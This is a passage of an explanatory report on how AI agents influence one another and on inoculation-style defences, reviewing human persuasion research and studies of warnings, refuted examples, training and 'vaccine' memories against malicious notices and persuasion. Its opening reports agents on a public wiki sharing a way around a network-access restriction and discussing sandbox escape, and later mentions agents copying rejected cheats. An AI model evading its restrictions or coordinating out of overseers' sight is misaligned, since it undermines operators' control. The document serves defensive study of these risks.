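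The clearest case of one agent taking up another's suggestion came on 20 June. An agent posted a way around a restriction on its network access, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had used the method successfully. This one case doesn't show how often agents adopt such suggestions, because nobody knows how many read the post and ignored it. The second agent's report is also unverified, and it doesn't show whether the agent was reluctant at first.

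The number of agents is uncertain. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 3,700 self-chosen names, while *The Mechanics of a Swarm* refers to roughly a thousand agents. If agents changed names, some apparent exchanges between agents may be one agent adding to its own notes. DSE wiki also keeps only edits longer than 64 characters, so replies such as "no" or "agreed" could be missing.

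Similar behaviour by many agents needn't mean that they influenced one another. noze compares the wiki to a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for a meeting place that people choose independently because each expects the others to choose it too. Models with the same training may choose the same places. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives some support for this, reporting that researchers found message boards partly by asking OpenAI's model Sol where it would look for them. An agent could therefore have reached the wiki without an invitation. The 14-minute case is better evidence of influence because the second agent said it had used the posted method.

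### A shared task and no task

The two sites fit the idea that agents ignore one another in casual conversation and influence one another when they work, but they don't establish it, because the sites also differed in other ways. A wiki agent could use a stranger's message to answer its next question, while a Moltbook agent gained nothing obvious by changing its subject. But Moltbook's agents also had thousands of owners and many personalities, whereas the wiki's agents all came from one company and may have been copies of the same model. The evidence of influence differs too. Nobody has repeated Li and colleagues' Moltbook calculation for the wiki, or looked on Moltbook for agents that copied useful methods.

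Human steering is much easier to discount on the wiki. OpenAI has acknowledged the agents, and they were active months before the public knew about them, so nobody was directing them for an audience. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI. Outsiders haven't seen the agents' full instructions or training, which might have encouraged them to cooperate.

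Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, partly by searching for names and phrases from the wiki. Most of the finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers usually can't tell who ran the agents. This kind of search will miss agents that write differently, and it could pick up people who imitated the style after the story broke.

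Without the agents' reasoning, agreement on both sites is hard to interpret. A wiki agent that used a posted answer might have checked it, trusted its source or run out of time. The wiki posts are also not independent observations, as *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, because the agents read and answer one another. The 18,000 posts therefore provide much less evidence than 18,000 separate trials would.

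Agents that read a message and did nothing are the most important missing group, because susceptibility depends on how many of them there were. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* uses the wiki operator's request logs, which might help identify some of them. The researchers on Microsoft's closed platform at least knew which messages were attacks, since they had sent them. Moltbook's operator could go further by randomly varying which posts appear at the top of each agent's feed and comparing what the agents do next.

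## Which defences carry over from inoculation research

An operator can rarely screen every message that other agents send, but it can prepare its own agent before the messages arrive. Psychologists have tried this on people since the early 1960s under the name inoculation, which means building resistance to persuasion by a warning and exposure to a weakened, refuted form of it. Much of the treatment is just text, so it is easy to try on a model. (Inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model to misbehave during training so that it misbehaves less without that instruction, is an unrelated training method.)

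### McGuire's experiments

William McGuire began with beliefs that people held firmly but had never had to defend. In an experiment published in 1961, he and Demetrios Papageorgis used health advice that nearly every student accepted, such as brushing your teeth after every meal. Some students first read arguments supporting the advice, while others read arguments against it, each followed by a refutation. Two days later, they all read an attack on the advice.

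Students' agreement averaged about 12.6 on a 15-point scale without any attack and 6.6 after an attack with no preparation. Reading supporting arguments beforehand raised the post-attack average only to 7.4, while reading refuted counterarguments raised it to 10.3. McGuire compared this to vaccination. Students who had read only supporting arguments had no reason to expect a challenge and no practice in answering one. Reading refuted counterarguments exposed students to a mild attack, which gave them both.

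Researchers still describe inoculation as having these two parts. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* calls them motivational threat (the desire to defend oneself against manipulation) and refutational pre-emption (seeing a weakened example of the attack in advance). The second is also known as prebunking.

An operator can't predict every argument an agent will meet, so a refutation is more useful if it also protects against arguments it doesn't address. In a second experiment, Papageorgis and McGuire found nearly as much protection when the later attack used arguments that the students hadn't seen refuted. In 2010, John Banas and Stephen Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation and found that refuting other arguments worked as well as refuting the ones used in the attack. Inoculated people resisted persuasion better than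 untreated people by 0.43 standard deviations, and better than people who had read only supporting arguments by 0.22.

Their results gave less support to the theory's account of motivation. People who felt more threatened by the coming attack did not resist it significantly better. The refutation may therefore provide most of the protection in people, so it is surprising that the warning has so far been more useful for models.

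### Recognising manipulation and resisting it

Newer treatments teach people about manipulative techniques instead of particular claims. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested 90-second videos, each about one technique, such as the false dichotomy, which presents two options as the only ones. Each video warned viewers about the technique, explained what was wrong with it and gave a harmless, funny example.

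In the first five experiments, viewers got better at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, but the effect on which posts they said they would share was only 0.10 to 0.22. People seem to learn to recognise a technique more readily than they change how they respond to it.

The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used. In 22,632 responses, viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often than similar users who hadn't seen a video. The standardised effect was 0.09, just under the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest.

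Even this estimate may be too high, because the viewers in the study may have been more attentive than the comparison group to begin with. They came from the 967,000 people who watched for at least 30 seconds, out of about 5.4 million who saw an advertisement. Every test headline used a manipulative technique, so the field study can't show whether the videos made people suspicious of ordinary headlines.

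Inoculation has had mixed effects on behaviour in simulated social media feeds. *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) found that it reduced engagement with real misinformation among 2,430 people in Britain, and that it worked better than labelling posts as false. But *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who can identify a technique when asked may not notice it unprompted.

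Protection also fades. Banas and Rains found that resistance was similar immediately and after a moderate delay, but declined after two weeks. In 2025, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published five experiments with 11,759 people, which found that texts and videos could still protect people after a month, while the effects of games faded faster. Boosters that refreshed people's memory of the lesson made the protection last longer.

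### Extremist recruiters and general distrust

The inoculation trials most similar to recruitment used extremist propaganda. Kurt Braddock had 357 people read either an inoculation message or a control message, followed by propaganda from a left-wing or right-wing extremist group. Inoculated people found the extremist group less credible. They also felt more reactance, the urge to resist when pressured, and people who felt more reactance were less willing to support the group. The inoculation message worked about equally well against both ideologies.

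Nabil Saleh and colleagues tested inoculation through practice instead of a message. In their trial with 291 people, some played a game in which they recruited for a fictional extremist group, while others played Tetris. Those who played the recruitment game became better at spotting manipulative messages and at judging who would be vulnerable to them.

Neither trial tested whether anyone turned down a real recruiter. Studies of religious converts found that recruiters also rely on friendship and frequent contact, which a short message can't easily reproduce. If inoculation works partly because people resent manipulation, as Braddock's result suggests, a model may need some other reason to resist.

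A more general criticism is that inoculation may make people distrust everything. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier experiments with inoculation games. They found that players became more likely to call any news item false, but no better at telling true news from false. Similarly, a model trained only to resist persuasion rejects valid corrections. The laboratory experiments with videos partly answer the criticism because they included neutral posts, and most of the videos made people better at telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones.

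### Warnings and refutations in a model's context

Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, tested both parts of inoculation on five models. They wrote 196 false notices that asked the reader to do something, such as hand over a password, make a payment or change an appointment. Each had a genuine counterpart from the same fictional organisation. The main test had three steps:

1. The model read a notice and rated its credibility from 1 to 7.
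2. A user asked the model to do what the notice required, using simulated tools.
3. The researchers recorded whether the model carried out the request.

Some runs added a warning, and others added a warning plus false examples with refutations, as in human prebunking. The table shows how often the models acted on each kind of notice. The refuted examples in the table were written as direct requests, like the attacks.

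| Model | False notices: no defence | False: warning | False: warning and refuted examples | Genuine notices: no defence | Genuine: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 63% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 57% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 11% | 89% | 48% |

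Compared with unrelated text of the same length, the warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3-14B. Adding refuted examples never worked better than the warning alone. Training data presumably includes a huge number of scams and refutations, so a few more may teach a model little, while a warning may prompt it to use what it has already learned.

The warning also made some models ignore genuine notices. It stopped Gemini 3.6 Flash from acting on 22 of every 100 false notices and 41 of every 100 genuine ones. If only one notice in ten were false, the warning would stop Gemini from acting on about 17 genuine notices for each harmful action it prevented. For Gemma-2-27B, the figure would be about three. Whether the warning is worth using therefore depends on the model, how common attacks are and how much damage they do.

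Making a model more suspicious isn't enough, because models often acted on notices they distrusted. Among false notices that a model had rated 3 or lower, the share it acted on ranged from 27% for Gemini to 99% for Qwen3-14B. Both kinds of prebunk made all five models better at rating genuine notices above false ones, but barely changed Qwen3-14B's actions. In another test, adding obvious signs of a scam to the notices lowered credibility ratings by almost a full point but harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points.

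Much of the harm came from the model obeying the user, who in the main test asked for exactly what the false notice required. When the user only forwarded the notice and told the model to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their original level. Correct actions on genuine notices fell by a similar proportion. An agent would probably be less susceptible to another agent's message if the user hadn't endorsed that message, but this test didn't include such a case.

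Some false notices were also impossible to check. Gemini refused every false request for a payment or password but acted on 48% of the false notices about schedules, locations and procedures. It had little information with which to judge those notices, and complying is often reasonable when a user asks for a routine change. An operator would need to give the agent a way to verify such claims.

### Looking for malicious intent

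A more elaborate defence has the model assess what the writer of a text is trying to achieve. Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues (2026), in *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection*, call this intent-based inoculation. The model first checks the text against a list of five malicious aims, such as undermining trust in public institutions, and explains its judgment on each. It then receives this analysis with a warning that the text may hide malicious intent, and decides whether the text is disinformation.

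The researchers compared this with three ordinary ways of asking five models the same question. They measured performance by the F1 score, which is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of disinformation texts the model flags, FP is the number of credible texts it flags, and FN is the number of disinformation texts it misses. On English texts, the average score rose 9%, from 0.716 to 0.778. Across six other languages, it rose by an average of 20%, with the largest gain in Estonian. Gains were larger for news articles than for social media posts, perhaps because articles contain more evidence of the writer's aims.

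A model's F1 score can rise even if the model becomes more distrustful of credible texts. Suppose a model reads 100 disinformation texts and 100 credible ones. It flags 60 of the disinformation texts and 10 of the credible ones, which gives an F1 score of 0.71. If it becomes more suspicious and flags 85 disinformation texts and 30 credible ones, its score rises to 0.79, even though it rejects three times as many credible texts. To judge the side effects, an operator would need the error rate on credible texts by itself.

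Intent-based inoculation also differs from inoculation in people because the model reads the complete text before it produces the "refutation", so it never practises on a weakened attack. The method is closer to asking a reader to think about who wrote an article and why. It might help a reviewer agent notice that an author has something to gain from a false claim. But Modzelewski and colleagues tested only whether models could label disinformation, and Kanaan and colleagues found that a model can distrust a message and still act on it.

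### Asking a model to assess a message or itself

Kanaan and colleagues found by accident that asking a model about a notice's credibility seems to protect it. When they removed the question, harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points, with increases of 27 points for requests involving passwords or payments and 7 for more routine notices. Tests that ask for a rating first can therefore make models look safer than they would be in normal use. Even so, asking the question doesn't reliably stop a model from acting on a notice it has just called untrustworthy.

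Asking a model how confident it is in its answer can make it easier to persuade. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave six models 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether social media posts were hateful, then argued for the wrong answer in up to four messages. After each message, they asked the question again separately, so a polite reply to the persuader wouldn't count as a change of answer.

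In half of the experiments, the model also had to state its confidence from 0 to 5. Average resistance fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Psychological research had suggested that it would rise, because people who express an attitude repeatedly tend to hold it more firmly. GPT-4o mini's resistance fell by about 19 percentage points. On questions about hateful posts, Qwen 2.5-7B's resistance to ordinary arguments fell from 61% to 5%. Two small models, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B, mostly became more resistant.

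Huang and colleagues suggest that stating a confidence level may expose uncertainty that would otherwise have had no effect, or may make it harder for the model to keep to its answer. Their result may differ from Kanaan and colleagues' because a credibility question is about the sender's message, while a confidence question can lead the model to doubt itself. This is only a guess, since the two studies used different models and tasks. An experiment could test it by having a reviewer agent rate either the author's evidence or its own confidence before deciding on the same proposal.

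### Practising both resistance and acceptance

A developer can also train a model on arguments, which is closer to the practice that McGuire gave his students. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' Persuasion-Balanced Training is useful here because it includes arguments that the model should accept. The method has five steps:

1. Two small models answer the same trivia question separately.
2. They take turns arguing. The persuader writes several messages, which use logic, emotion or claims of expertise. The target writes one reply that tends to accept the other's view and one that tends to resist it. Each message starts a new branch, so the result is a tree of possible conversations. A branch ends after four turns or when the models agree.
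3. A program scores every message by whether its answer is correct and whether it leads to correct answers later.
4. The researchers compare messages that reply to the same point but give different answers. The one with the higher score becomes the preferred example. They discard some examples of resistance, which are more common, so that the model sees as many cases of justified acceptance.
5. The model being trained first learns to imitate the preferred messages. It then learns to make them more probable relative to the rejected ones.

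If y is a message and y′ stands for each message that directly follows it, the score is

s(y) = correct(y) + Σ s(y′)

where correct(y) is 1 if the message gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target's answer is right and the persuader's is wrong. If the target resists, it earns 1 point for its answer, and if two of the three messages that follow are also correct and end the discussion, its total is 3. If it gives in and the conversation ends there, it scores 0. When the persuader is right, the same calculation usually favours giving in.

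The next table shows how different kinds of training affected Llama-3.1-70B. The first column comes from a test with only false arguments, and the other two from a test split evenly between false arguments and valid corrections.

| Training | Adopted misinformation | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a valid correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 55% | 62% |
| Acceptance only | 86% | 42% | 66% |
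| Resistance only | 15% | 51% | 14% |
| Balanced | 23% | 80% | 69% |

The resistance-only model scored best in the first column but worse than the untrained model on both other measures, so a developer who looked only at the first column would choose the wrong model. Part of the reason is that the better reply in every training example resisted the other model. The model could therefore succeed by always disagreeing, without learning when an argument was good. In some training runs, it also stopped answering questions, which helps explain why it kept fewer correct answers. If the examples are balanced, a model can't succeed by always agreeing or always disagreeing.

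The balanced model also worked better in a team. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired a 70B model without this training with a weaker 8B one, the team did much worse if the stronger model answered first, because it then also read the other's arguments first and often gave in. Balanced training of the stronger model mostly removed this problem and raised the team's average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. These are 2024 models, so we can infer little about current ones from these numbers, but the reason to balance the examples doesn't depend on the model.

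The method requires questions with known answers. A developer could create some for a reviewer agent by planting flaws in proposals and having authors defend both flawed and sound versions. Producing correct labels for arguments about whether to join another agent's project would be much harder.

### Training on a model's own failures

Huang and colleagues tried a more direct approach. They collected questions on which each model had given in to a false argument, then trained the model on 400 of them to point out the persuader's tactics and keep its answer. They also tested a simple instruction to maintain correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments. The table shows how often the models resisted, without any request for confidence:

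| Model | No defence | Instruction only | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 33% | 60% | 63% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 39% | 42% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 13% | 39% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 9% | 25% | 12% |

Training made GPT-4o mini almost impossible to mislead but barely affected the two Llama models, even though they were trained on their own mistakes. The instruction worked nearly as well as training for most models, and better than training for both Llamas. An operator could therefore try the instruction first, since it takes almost no effort.

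The different results don't necessarily mean that some models are harder to inoculate, because the training methods also differed. The researchers trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's own service and the others with a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Llama-3.1-70B also responded well to balanced training on a different kind of data, so the results don't show that Llama models can't learn to resist.

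Every argument in this test was for a wrong answer, so even a 99% success rate doesn't show whether a trained model would still accept a valid correction. Huang and colleagues checked only whether the trained models could still answer questions correctly before any persuasion, and most could.

Kanaan and colleagues avoided this problem by training two models on 249 false notices to refuse and 249 genuine ones to act on. They tested the models on 204 real attacks, including scam text messages. When the models rated each message's credibility first, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful actions fell from 78% to 27%, and Gemma-2-9B's from 87% to 16%. Llama still acted on 97% of genuine requests, but Gemma acted on only 84%, down from 98% before training.

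Comparison models trained only on genuine notices became more susceptible, with Llama's rate of harmful actions rising to 97% and Gemma's to 99%. Teaching an agent to complete ordinary requests may therefore weaken its defences unless the training also includes requests it should refuse.

Much of the protection depended on the credibility question. Without it, the trained Llama model carried out 71% of the attacks and the trained Gemma model 44%. Llama's results also varied so much between training runs that its improvement over the comparison group was no longer statistically reliable. The models had apparently learned to act on a low credibility rating more than to look for attacks unprompted.

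### False memories of resisting an attack

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre, 2025) tested defences for a team of agents in which an attacker had taken over one member and used it to spread malicious instructions to the others. Before the attack, some agents received a "vaccine", a false memory of having handled a malicious message safely, which researchers can't easily give to people. Others received a general instruction to be careful.

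Both defences reduced the spread of malicious instructions, but general safety instructions also made the agents much less cooperative. Average cooperation was between 52% and 61% with those instructions, compared with about 87% both with vaccine memories and without any defence. The memories may have done less damage to cooperation because they show the agent a particular kind of message to refuse, whereas an agent given a general instruction has to decide how suspicious to be of everything else.

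Consistency might explain the protection as well. Jordan found that some models are less likely to grant a request after refusing a related one, so an operator could use this commitment effect as a defence by planting a false record of a refusal in an agent's context. If models merely continue whatever pattern is in their context, the operator could instead use a real record of another agent refusing a similar attack. This would be less likely to work for models such as the Claude judges in Suttle and Lillis's study, which often reversed their own earlier verdicts.

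An agent shown an attack could also learn to use it. Vaid's agents copied some cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them, so an operator should test whether a refuted example makes the behaviour more or less common. The risk is probably greatest when the example contains a working method that the agent wouldn't have thought of. A memory of refusing to reveal a password contains very little that an attacker could use.

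Agents may sometimes write this kind of protective text themselves, such as the privacy principles that spread on Microsoft's platform. The text changes how an agent reads messages from any sender, whereas trust scores adjust how much weight each sender gets.

### New tactics

McGuire's students resisted arguments that they hadn't seen refuted, and some evidence suggests that inoculation may work as broadly outside the laboratory. *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation* (Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden, 2022) found that a 15-minute game protected players against real viral misinformation that used the techniques it taught. Roozenbeek and colleagues also describe research in which videos built resistance to both radical Islamist and Islamophobic content. In their own study of YouTube videos, though, they couldn't test whether learning about one technique protects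 people against another.

For models, protection seems to extend to new topics more reliably than to new tactics. Kanaan and colleagues trained a model on invented notices and found that this protected it against real attacks, but the model used the same tools in training and testing. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues trained models on trivia and found that they improved on other factual questions and on common-sense reasoning. Their misinformation test used logical arguments, a tactic the persuaders had also used in training.

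One of their tests did use an unfamiliar form of pressure. The training had consisted of full arguments, but in this test the researchers replied to Llama-3.1-70B's answer only that they didn't think so and asked whether it was sure. This lowered the model's accuracy from 73% to 40% before balanced training, but after the training its accuracy stayed at 73%.

That is encouraging, but a bare challenge is a weak attack on a model that has learned to compare the plausibility of two answers, because the challenge offers no alternative answer. A persuader with a plausible falsehood would be a harder test, as would an attacker that knows about the defence and changes its messages until one works. Kanaan and colleagues leave that second test to future research. A list of human manipulation techniques would also miss some attacks that work on models, such as the invented treaty on coffee prices.

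None of these experiments tested recruitment. Many of the agents at OpenAI that volunteered to sacrifice their own tasks believed they had nothing left to lose. An operator could warn agents that a peer might use this belief to recruit them, and explain that a hopeless task doesn't entitle them to join another project. To find out whether this works, researchers would need to send the same appeal to warned and unwarned agents, and check that warned agents still accept legitimate requests for help.

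### Long tasks

People lose their protection partly because they forget the lesson. A model doesn't forget a warning in this way while it remains in its context, but it may stop following the warning after several unrelated exchanges, as Gemma-4-31B did with an earlier instruction in Kariyappa and Suh's test. The same could happen to a warning given at the start of a task that lasts for days, and the warning could also be lost if the system shortens the context.

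Studies have tested the defences in this section only briefly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' conversations lasted a few turns, Huang and colleagues' persuaders sent at most four messages, and Kanaan and colleagues measured only immediate effects. The effect of training might last longer because training changes the model itself, and that change remains when the context is erased. But results were weaker without a credibility question, which suggests that even a trained model may need a reminder at the right moment.

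For an agent, a booster could be a line of text that the system inserts before a payment, an approval or another action that is hard to undo. Kanaan and colleagues tested something similar by reminding models of the credibility rating the models had just given. Harmful actions fell by 16 percentage points on average, about as much as with a warning. Gemma-2-9B, which the warning had barely helped, acted on 56% of the false notices after the reminder, down from 83% without a defence. Qwen3-14B still acted on 99%, so for some models the system would have to block the action until someone had checked the claim.
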